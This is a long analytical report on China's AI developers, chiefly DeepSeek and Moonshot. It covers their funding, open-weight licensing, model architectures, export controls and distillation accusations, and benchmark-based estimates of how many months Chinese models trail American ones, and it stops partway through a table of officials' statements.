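*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that DeepSeek began as a side project at a hedge fund that trades using mathematical models. By early November 2026, DeepSeek had raised 105.5 billion yuan, with the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as lead investors, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. That is more than 30 times what the science ministry offered in the China Brain Project's entire 2021 round.

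Alibaba both backs Moonshot and competes with it (Liu, *Another ‘DeepSeek moment’?*, 2026). Alibaba's Qwen models have a large market of their own, and Apple has agreed to build Qwen into Apple Intelligence, according to Eastmoney's *DeepSeek 最新发布* (2026).

The state's share of the funding is harder to establish. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire thinks government subsidies probably help DeepSeek keep its prices low, particularly because it works closely with the chipmaker Huawei, but he gives no figure.

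Many Chinese companies besides these four have their own model families. Gul's list includes ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun, Baichuan and MiniMax. The phone maker Xiaomi released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they handled nearly a fifth of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent models. The food-delivery company Meituan reached OpenRouter's top three in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0. This level of use shows that China could lose one or two leading developers and still have several others, but it doesn't show that either company's models are among the most capable, because use depends heavily on price.

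### Why most of them publish their weights

A company that gives away its model can still earn money from it. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone download, alter and use the model for free, with two main conditions. A business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million a year. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

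Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that can't serve all its customers. Moonshot stopped taking new K3 subscriptions within days of the model's launch in July 2026 because demand exceeded its computing power, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Once the weights were public, other companies could run K3 on their own chips. NVIDIA has offered K3 on its website since August (NVIDIA, 2026).

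The companies also benefit from one another's publications. K3 uses a compressed form of attention that DeepSeek introduced in 2024. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method of adjusting weights that Moonshot had improved for its previous model, *Kimi K2* (2025). This openness probably saves each company some expensive experiments, but it doesn't give Chinese companies an exclusive advantage, because American developers can copy the ideas too.

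Companies that publish their models' weights still keep much else secret. NVIDIA's page lists the size, sources and collection methods of K3's training data as undisclosed. Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot also released no information about the computing used to train the newer model. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, which Bloomberg reported in November, suggests that openness is a business choice companies can reverse.

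Governments may also restrict it. In October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026). The draft would approve open-source technology automatically, so it would change little at first, but it would create an approval system that the government could later tighten. That month, the US Department of Homeland Security restricted DeepSeek and its models in federal civilian procurement.

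### The same basic training recipe

The technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a transformer with the usual pre-training and post-training. DeepSeek trained the larger model, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion tokens. The company then trained separate specialist models in subjects such as mathematics, programming and using software tools. It trained each specialist first on good examples and then with reinforcement learning.

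To combine more than ten specialists in one model, DeepSeek used "on-policy distillation". The combined model, or student, writes its own answer. At each token, a specialist acting as teacher shows how probable it considers every possible next token, and training reduces the difference

D = Σ p(y) · ln( p(y) / q(y) )

where p(y) is the student's probability for token y and q(y) is the teacher's. Suppose the student gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Then D = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It falls to zero when the two agree. Because the student practises on its own text, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

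Moonshot followed nearly the same steps for K3. It trained nine specialist models, for different subjects and amounts of reasoning, and distilled them into one, according to notes on the technical report in Hugging Face's *Kimi K3*. K3.1 Pro starts from the same pre-trained model and adds much more reinforcement learning, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says covers hundreds of fields.

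American companies also combine transformers, pre-training and reinforcement learning. They publish less about their methods, so outsiders can compare the general approach but not every detail. McGuire, who is sceptical of DeepSeek in other ways, concludes from V4's design that Chinese laboratories are largely keeping up with the efficiency improvements in closed American models.

### How Kimi K3 saves computing

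K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, nearly three times as many as K2. Using all of them for every token would take an enormous amount of computation, and K3's design avoids this in several ways. The table compares K3 with a simpler model of the same size, using the specifications on K3's Hugging Face page.

| | Kimi K3 | Simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used for each token | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion |
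| Numbers sent to the 16 chosen experts, per token and layer | 57,344 | 114,688 |
| Layers whose memory grows with the text | 24 | 93 |
| Storage for the weights | About 1.5 terabytes | 5.6 terabytes |

**Experts.** K3 is a mixture of experts, like the larger SpikingBrain 1.0 model, but is far bigger. In all but one layer, each token goes to 16 of 896 experts and two shared ones. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may go to any of the other experts. The design works best with many users because each expert receives, on average, only one in 56 tokens. The system has to process 1,792 tokens together to give each expert an average of 32. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends running the model on at least 64 linked chips, so few people who download it can run it efficiently.

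**Smaller messages.** The experts are spread over many chips, and sending tokens between chips takes time. Before sending a token, K3 shortens the list of numbers that represents it from 7,168 to 3,584, so sending it to 16 experts creates only as much traffic as sending the full list to eight. Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* explains that the shared experts still use the full list. The router must also spread the work evenly, because chips with idle experts would otherwise wait for the busy ones.

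**Attention.** Of K3's 93 layers, 69 use Kimi Delta Attention, a form of linear attention. The other 24 use full attention, which keeps the exact details that linear attention can lose. The basic linear attention that SpikingBrain's developers started from only adds to its summary, but the delta version first checks what the summary already holds:

S_t = S_{t−1} + β · k_tᵀ ( v_t − k_t S_{t−1} )

Here k and v are the token's key and value, and β sets the strength of the correction. Suppose k and v are single numbers, β is 1, and the summary holds the value 5 for the key 1. If a new token has the same key and the value 4, simple addition would make the summary 9, but the delta rule replaces the 5 with 4. K3 also lets old information fade. Moonshot reports that this kind of attention generates text up to 6.3 times faster when there are a million tokens of earlier text.

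In the seven 2026 models that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) compares, typically about one layer in four uses full attention. SpikingBrain 2.0 has a similar mix of layers. Before using this pattern in K3, Moonshot tested it in a model with 1/58 as many weights.

**Low precision.** K3 stores its weights in a format called MXFP4, which uses four bits for each number instead of the usual 16. Four bits can represent only zero and seven sizes, positive or negative: 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Each group of 32 weights therefore shares a scale, which multiplies the four-bit values. With a scale of 0.0625, a weight of 0.34 becomes 5.44, which rounds to 6 and stands for 0.375. These rounding errors could damage a finished model, so Moonshot rounded the weights throughout post-training to let K3 adapt to the errors. The table's estimate of 1.5 terabytes assumes this format for every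 weight. The saving applies to post-training and everyday use, but not to the earlier pre-training.

K3 also changes how results pass between layers. An ordinary transformer adds each layer's output to a running total. K3's "attention residuals" instead let a layer draw selectively on earlier results, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains. Moonshot estimates that this makes training about 25 per cent more efficient, with less than 2 per cent overhead.

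Moonshot says that, overall, K3 turns computing into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, which would mean its methods need about 40 per cent of the computing to reach a given level. Moonshot measured this itself, and the figure includes gains from better data and training recipes, so it doesn't show how much the architecture contributed. K3 still needed a lot of computing, because it uses more than three times as many weights per token as K2.

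Scarcity probably encouraged these choices, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Google researchers developed mixtures of experts long before the export controls, and any company would like to spend less. The footnotes to K3's test results contain more direct evidence of scarcity. Moonshot ran some programming tests on H20s, chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules, although the official version of one test calls for the stronger H100.

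### DeepSeek V4 and the chips it runs on

DeepSeek took a different approach to long texts. V4 doesn't use a single running summary. It merges the stored keys and values of neighbouring tokens, in two kinds of layer:

- The first kind merges small groups of tokens, then selects the best matches, much as SpikingBrain 2.0's sparse softmax layers do. If it merged four tokens at a time, a million-token text would leave 250,000 entries to search.
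- The second kind merges much larger groups. So few entries remain that the layer can compare the current token with all of them.

Both also keep a short window of recent tokens in full. For a million-token text, DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro needs 27 per cent as much arithmetic per new token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10 per cent as much attention memory. The estimates for the smaller V4-Flash are 10 and 7 per cent. The savings are smaller for short texts, where attention is a small part of the computation.

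DeepSeek also stores the weights of V4's experts in four bits each. This saves memory but doesn't speed up the main calculation on existing chips, which multiply a four-bit number by an eight-bit one no faster than they multiply two eight-bit numbers. According to the report, future hardware could do this multiplication a third more efficiently.

The newer *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) nearly halves the computation needed to read a prompt. Its first 20 layers process the prompt, and most of the prompt's tokens then skip the full calculation in the last 20. This is useful for AI agents that keep taking in new files and results. DeepSeek said its October update also gives shorter answers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026), and shorter answers take less computation to generate.

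V4's report also describes a way to work around slow connections between chips. DeepSeek divides the experts into "waves", so that chips can calculate with one wave while they exchange data for the next. For each token sent to an expert, V4-Pro performs 6hd operations and moves 3h bytes, where h is the length of the token's list of numbers and d is the expert's width. The ratio is 2d, or 6,144 operations per byte. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second therefore needs a connection of only about 163 gigabytes per second to avoid waiting for data, and a faster connection would help little.

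DeepSeek tested this method on both Nvidia processors and Huawei's Ascend chips. In general use, it was 1.50 to 1.73 times faster than a good conventional program, and it was up to 1.96 times faster where quick responses matter most. The tests are solid evidence that DeepSeek has put serious work into Chinese hardware. However, the company published only the Nvidia version, and the tests covered running a model, not training one.

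DeepSeek doesn't say in the report which chips it used to train V4. McGuire thinks the omission is significant because DeepSeek did name the chips in its paper on V3. American officials say that DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from export to China. The omission is consistent with that accusation, but a company might also keep its suppliers secret for commercial or political reasons.

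### Export controls and Chinese chips

The shortage of computing power is better documented than the smuggling. Moonshot's pause in subscriptions is on record, and McGuire reports that DeepSeek admitted in April that it lacked the chips to offer V4-Pro to most customers. In both cases the shortage was of chips for serving users, but a company can often use the same chips for research, so heavy customer demand also leaves fewer for training.

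Much less is public about how the companies obtain restricted chips. *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* (Yu, 2026) describes allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware to develop K3. *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026) relays a report that the company wanted more Blackwell chips for a much larger successor to K3. Chinese companies could use such chips without smuggling them, by renting them in data centres abroad.

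The United States moved to restrict that route in November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for advanced AI chips intended for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule as part of a wider American effort against methods that Chinese developers have long relied on.

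Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is a worst-case forecast, and the rule may leave Moonshot some access through licences or smaller suppliers. The six-month figure must count intermediate versions such as K2.5, because K2 and K3 were already a year apart. The report is still useful evidence that Moonshot depends heavily on computing outside China.

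Chinese chips could eventually reduce that dependence. Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on them. This is a bigger achievement than training SpikingBrain on MetaX chips because LongCat competes commercially with other large models. Producing enough chips is the harder problem. Moonshot would have little reason to seek Blackwells or rent computers abroad if Chinese manufacturers could already supply enough good chips at a reasonable price. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect the new restrictions to hurt in the short term and to strengthen China's incentive to develop its own chips.

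### The dispute over distillation

American companies accuse their Chinese rivals of a different kind of distillation from the one in V4's report. DeepSeek's published method needs the teacher model's probability for every possible token, which a company can get from its own specialist models but not normally from a rival's closed model. A company can still collect the closed model's written answers, which can include solved problems, computer code and records of tool use, and use them as training examples.

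Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all said that Chinese developers extract capabilities from American models on a large scale. The most specific accusation names DeepSeek and concerns more than 24,000 fake accounts and 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's Claude models. In April 2026, the day before DeepSeek released V4, the White House also accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" campaigns. In July, Moonshot was accused of extracting capabilities from American models for K3.

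Anthropic's figures deserve some weight because it can see its own account records, but outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts or what happened to the answers. The American companies also have a commercial interest in tighter restrictions on their competitors.

Reuters provided more independent evidence in November. Its reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). They found that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated methods to train domestic models on the output of leading American ones. This is strong evidence that the practice is common in China, but it doesn't establish how much any particular model, such as V4 or K3, benefited from it.

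DeepSeek responded to the accusation for an earlier model, R1, in a 2025 *Nature* paper. It acknowledged that web pages in R1's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not included them deliberately. That is plausible, since such text is common online, but it doesn't address the later claims about fake accounts. Moonshot's account of K3 describes distillation only from specialist models that the company trained itself. It doesn't describe the other training data, which leaves open whether Moonshot used American models' answers at an earlier stage.

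The size of the benefit is also uncertain. McGuire says distillation saves DeepSeek hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in research costs, but doesn't show how he reached that figure. Copied answers could shorten post-training, but they would not supply the method DeepSeek's V4 uses to compress attention or the system Moonshot's K3 uses to balance 896 experts. The companies have described both in enough detail for other engineers to examine.

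## How far are Chinese models behind American ones?

At the end of 2026, the best Chinese language models perform about as well as the best American models released three to seven months earlier. Published estimates of the gap for this year's models vary from a few weeks to eight months, mainly because testers choose different questions. Some also give it as a percentage, which is hard to convert into months.

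### How CAISI turns test scores into months

The estimate with the clearest method comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used item response theory, which examiners developed to place students and exam questions on one scale. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is

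p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks (standard sets of tasks). A task is rated difficult if most models fail it, and a model is rated able if it solves many difficult tasks.

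CAISI then converts ability into points, with 400 points for every tenfold increase in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). V4 has 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, has 1260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has odds 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high as V4's on the same task. On a task that V4 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1 and it succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. The table repeats the calculation for a harder and an easier task.

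| V4's chance | V4's odds | GPT-5.5's odds | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1.6 | 61% |
| 50% | 1 | 14 | 93% |
| 90% | 9 | 127 | 99% |

CAISI converts the gap from points to months by plotting each country's best public models by release date and finding when American models were about as capable as V4. The closest match was GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, about eight months before V4.

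CAISI gives V4's score a statistical margin of error of 28 points either way. American models gained roughly 460 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or about 55 a month, so that margin changes the estimated lag by only about half a month. The choice of tests matters far more. CAISI weights cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics equally, and a different mix would produce a different lag.

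### The published estimates

DeepSeek's own technical report put V4 three to six months behind the leading models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which followed in June 2026, did better than V4. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025.

Epoch AI also combines many tests into one index and has followed Chinese models since 2023. Its *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compares open-weight models with closed ones, rather than Chinese models with American ones. But the leading open-weight models of early 2026 were Chinese, so its estimate is a fair guide to the Chinese lag in those months.

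Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests on new models, publishes the scores used in several other estimates. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open-weight model to the first closed model with the same score on the company's Intelligence Index. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, does the same with the company's newer Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale.

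Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested only cyber skills, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The percentages come from Stanford University's AI Index and Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports figures from both, and ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an earlier Bloomberg figure.

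| Date | Model | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| To Dec 2025 | Best Chinese models since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| March 2026 | Best of each country | Stanford, in China Daily | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | About 8 months |
| May 2026 | Best open-weight models since January | Edwards and Emberson, Epoch AI's index | 4 months on average |
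| June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Intelligence Index | 2.2 months; 3.4 months |
| June 2026 | Best of each country | Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | 6% |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | CAISI, several domains | Level with GPT-5.2 (6 months) |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | AISI, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Oct 2026 | Best of each country | Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | About 3% |
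| 4 Nov 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, Progress Index | 64 days |
| 3 Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, Progress Index | 93 days |
| Dec 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | AISI, simulated network attacks | Level with Claude Mythos 5 of June 2026 (4 to 5 months) |

Estimates of a single model's lag are less precise than these numbers make them look. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, at 151.6, with a likely range of 148 to 159. That range includes the scores of both GPT-5, which was then eight months old, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. Some of the uncertainty probably affects all models alike and cancels out in a comparison, but averages over several models are still more reliable.

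### Easy tests hide the gap

On OTIS-AIME-2025, a set of 30 school competition problems, V4 scored 97 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 100, a difference of about one problem. On PortBench, where a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

CAISI's formula explains much of this contrast. With its 14-to-1 advantage, GPT-5.5 would have a success rate 43 percentage points higher than V4's on a task that V4 solves half the time, but only 9 points higher on one that V4 solves 90 per cent of the time. The gap shrinks because neither model can score above 100 per cent. On a test with equal numbers of the three kinds of task in the first table, V4 would score 50 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 85, a gap close to the one on PortBench.

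This makes percentage gaps hard to interpret. V4 was 3 per cent behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics test and 44 per cent behind on PortBench. The gap measured by Bloomberg Intelligence fell from 9 per cent in May to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September. Some of that fall must be real, because several Chinese companies released much better models in those months. But the gap would also shrink if both countries' models got closer to full marks. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against using one set of benchmarks for all models, since each benchmark belongs to a particular period.

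Percentage gaps also depend on where a scale starts. V4's 800 points are 37 per cent below GPT-5.5's 1,260. If CAISI added 1,000 points to every score, all its predictions would stay the same, but V4 would be only 20 per cent below GPT-5.5.

Artificial Analysis's two indexes show very different gaps between the same two models. On the Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368, a gap of 8 per cent. On the Intelligence Index, the gap is about 28 per cent. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gives K3.1 Pro's score as 46 or 47, and Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.2 a 65 in November. EconoTimes also puts K3.1 Pro only 11 or 12 points behind the leaders, which doesn't match Fable 5.2's score of 65.

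Small differences on easy tests can also come from how the tests are run. On three mathematics benchmarks, CAISI used an answer format that Z.ai recommends, and scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. That difference is larger than the gap Bloomberg Intelligence reported in October.

### Self-reported and held-out scores

Developers choose which results to publish. CAISI calculated that the scores in DeepSeek's report would put V4 level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. DeepSeek's stated lag of three to six months was therefore more modest than its own scores implied. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on programming, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Moonshot's published results for Kimi K3 have it beating Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count in scaling01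 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

This doesn't mean the companies invented their scores. CAISI repeated one of DeepSeek's tests, GPQA-Diamond, and got the same result. The estimated lag grew from two months to eight because CAISI used other benchmarks, which it had chosen before seeing the results.

Two of those benchmarks, PortBench and the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, were held-out tests, whose questions are not public. On the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 questions, which are abstract puzzles, V4 scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. A model may have seen public questions and their answers in training, and a developer can also practise on similar ones. A large drop between a public test and a held-out one is therefore a warning sign that the public score may overstate the model's ability. But in CAISI's software engineering results, some American models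 show the same drop.

| Model | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79% | 60% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73% | 41% |

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, lost 32 points and V4 lost 30. Either both models were overfitted to the public test, or PortBench is harder for weaker models. Results on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a collection of hacking puzzles, give some support to the second explanation. Its questions are public, yet V4 scored only 32 per cent, against 71 for GPT-5.5.

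Independent testing doesn't solve the problem if the questions are public. Artificial Analysis runs its own tests, yet its Intelligence Index puts V4 only 2.2 months behind, much like DeepSeek's own scores. Testers could learn more by writing new questions that match an old public benchmark in type and difficulty. If Chinese models then lost more points than American models with similar public scores, the likely reason would be training on the old questions.

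### The gap depends on the skill

Assessments of Kimi K3 differed widely within ten days of its release in July 2026. Artificial Analysis placed it within three points of Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

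The British and American institutes then tested K3's ability to attack computer systems. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 failed to run code of its own choosing on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. K3's overall score on these tasks was 32.2 per cent, compared with an American average of 76.2 per cent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

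Chinese models seem to be further behind on such long tasks than on short ones. On the 70 short cyber tasks in AISI's July study, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models from four months earlier. In the network attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 lagged by more than seven months on that test, since it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best hacking models even when new. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also says its set-up probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly.

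Chinese models have since improved on long attacks. In AISI's December tests, K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. On one, K3.1 Pro completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. That difference could easily be luck. Neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

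The lag varies by skill. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index. On a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs, open-weight models were about seven months behind (Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*). Chinese models are strong at mathematics. In late 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking beat GPT-5 on one of two mathematics tests, but it trailed the older Claude Opus 4 on software engineering and both cyber tests.

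### The gap at a given price

These estimates compare the best results that models can achieve, whatever the cost. A customer with a fixed budget may see a smaller gap. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated an average cost of $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 45 times less. AISI used the developers' advertised prices, which may differ from the true cost of the computing.

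V4's cost advantage nearly disappears when it is compared with small American models. GPT-5.4 mini scores 749 on CAISI's scale, close to V4's 800. CAISI found V4 cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more. V4's low price is therefore partly due to its being below the frontier, where any developer can charge less.

### Models that the public cannot use

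Most estimates count only models that anyone can pay to use. Martin (2026) explains in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models so that it can monitor and block dangerous requests. CAISI left these models out of its chart for V4 but listed one, Mythos Preview, in its results for GLM-5.2. On the exploit-writing test later given to K3, Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and GLM-5.2 scored 21. Including Mythos Preview nearly doubles the American lead on this test. On PortBench it makes little difference, since Mythos Preview scored 80 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

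The lag in months is usually measured from the date an American model first reached the Chinese model's level, so a later American model that scores far higher can widen the lead in points without lengthening the lag. Counting private American models lengthens the lag only if one of them reached that level before any public model did.

For example, if OpenAI had finished a model as good as GPT-5 three months before it released GPT-5, V4 would have appeared 11 months after the first American model of its level, not eight. But DeepSeek must also have spent time preparing V4 for release, so the lag between the laboratories would change only by the difference between their delays, which outsiders don't know. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models. American laboratories could well be further ahead than the public comparisons indicate, but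 outsiders can't tell from those comparisons by how much.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Raschka's two figures for K3.1 Pro both compare it with Claude Fable 5.1. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, Claude Fable 5.1 had been at that level for 64 days. By 3 December it had been there for 93 days, although neither model's score had changed. This lag grows by one day every day until a better Chinese model appears, so it is always smallest when measured on the release date. It also depends on what counts as a release. Moonshot had already offered K3.1 Pro as a service on 23 October, and measuring the lag on that day gives 52 days.

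Estimating how long Chinese companies will take to match today's best American model requires a forecast, not just a measure of how far behind they have been. Figures in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) illustrate the difference, using data from METR, a research group that measures a task's length by how long it takes a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. On this measure, open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones. The closed models' limit doubled every 5.5 months, so they could handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as those open-weight models could handle.

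The open-weight models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At that rate, they would reach the closed models' present limit in 3.1 months, even though the closed models had reached the open-weight models' present limit 4.4 months earlier. If both trends continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months.

An earlier forecast of this kind has already failed. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) fitted a straight line in June 2026 to the shrinking gap on the Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on 3 December. Dborin doubted the result because the average lag over 18 separate benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. Much of the improvement had come from programming. When the date arrived, the lag on the Progress Index was 93 days.

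### Where the gap stands, and which way it is moving

By the best-supported estimates, K3.1 Pro is about three months behind American models on Artificial Analysis's general tests and four to five months behind on AISI's cyber tests. CAISI's broader estimates, which include held-out tests, are eight months for V4 and six for GLM-5.2, both older models. K3.1 Pro is better than both, but American models have improved as well. This evidence fits a gap of three to seven months. The gap is more likely to be in the lower half of that range for mathematics and other skills that public tests cover well, and in the upper half for long tasks that a model must complete on its own.

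The gap narrowed between late 2024 and mid-2026. On the Intelligence Index, DeepSeek V3 was nearly ten months behind in December 2024, while V4 and GLM-5.2 were between two and three and a half months behind. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 and four to seven months by July 2026. Both series show the gap narrowing, although they use different tests. Dborin's average stayed flat, which is the main evidence against a general narrowing and suggests that the gains were uneven.

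In Epoch AI's figures, the average lag of open-weight models rose from three months in 2023–2025 to four in early 2026. This doesn't show that Chinese models fell further behind, because the earlier average included American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was only 71 days behind at its release by Raschka's count.

The gap has shown no clear trend since July 2026. AISI says the cyber gap "has broadly held". K3 was 95 days behind when it was released and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind at its own release, but by December K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to almost 95 days.

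Less frequent Chinese releases could widen the gap again. If each model is two months behind when it appears and the next one follows six months later, the average lag is five months. With a year between releases, it would be eight months. Moonshot reportedly fears a wait that long if it loses its computing abroad. Releases by other Chinese companies in between would reduce the average lag.

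## Do Western governments and laboratories understate China's progress?

The complaint that Western governments and laboratories understate China's progress is partly right. In 2024 at least one prominent American adviser thought China was two or three years behind, when the gap was usually less than a year, and DeepSeek's success in January 2025 surprised many people in Washington. Since then, Western assessments have both understated and overstated China's progress. Officials say little in public about Chinese AI outside language models, but that work has not yet produced a surprise.

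The complaint is that officials and laboratory heads publish lower estimates of China's progress than the evidence warrants, that Chinese releases have repeatedly surprised them, and that they don't look at work outside language models. The answers to these claims differ for governments and companies.

### What officials and company heads said

*Trump says the U.S. leads China ‘by a lot’ in AI* (Tuquero, 2026) compared several public statements for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Eric Schmidt's estimate comes from CEOInterviews' *Eric Schmidt on US-China AI competition*. David Sacks's two estimates come from *China is only 3-6 months behind US in AI, Trump official says* (Alper, 2025) and the newsletter Market Briefs. Howard Lutnick made his remark when the government published NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

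The table compares each statement with test results from the same time or later. Where no other test is listed, the comparison is with Epoch AI's average lag of seven months for 2023–2025 (range four to 14 months).

| Date | Speaker | China's position | Test results | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google | Two or three years behind | 4 to 14 months | Gap much too long |
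| June 2025 | David Sacks, White House AI adviser | Three to six months behind | 7 months on average | Gap slightly too short |
| Sept 2025 | Jensen Huang, head of Nvidia | "Nanoseconds" behind | 7 months on average | Gap much too short |
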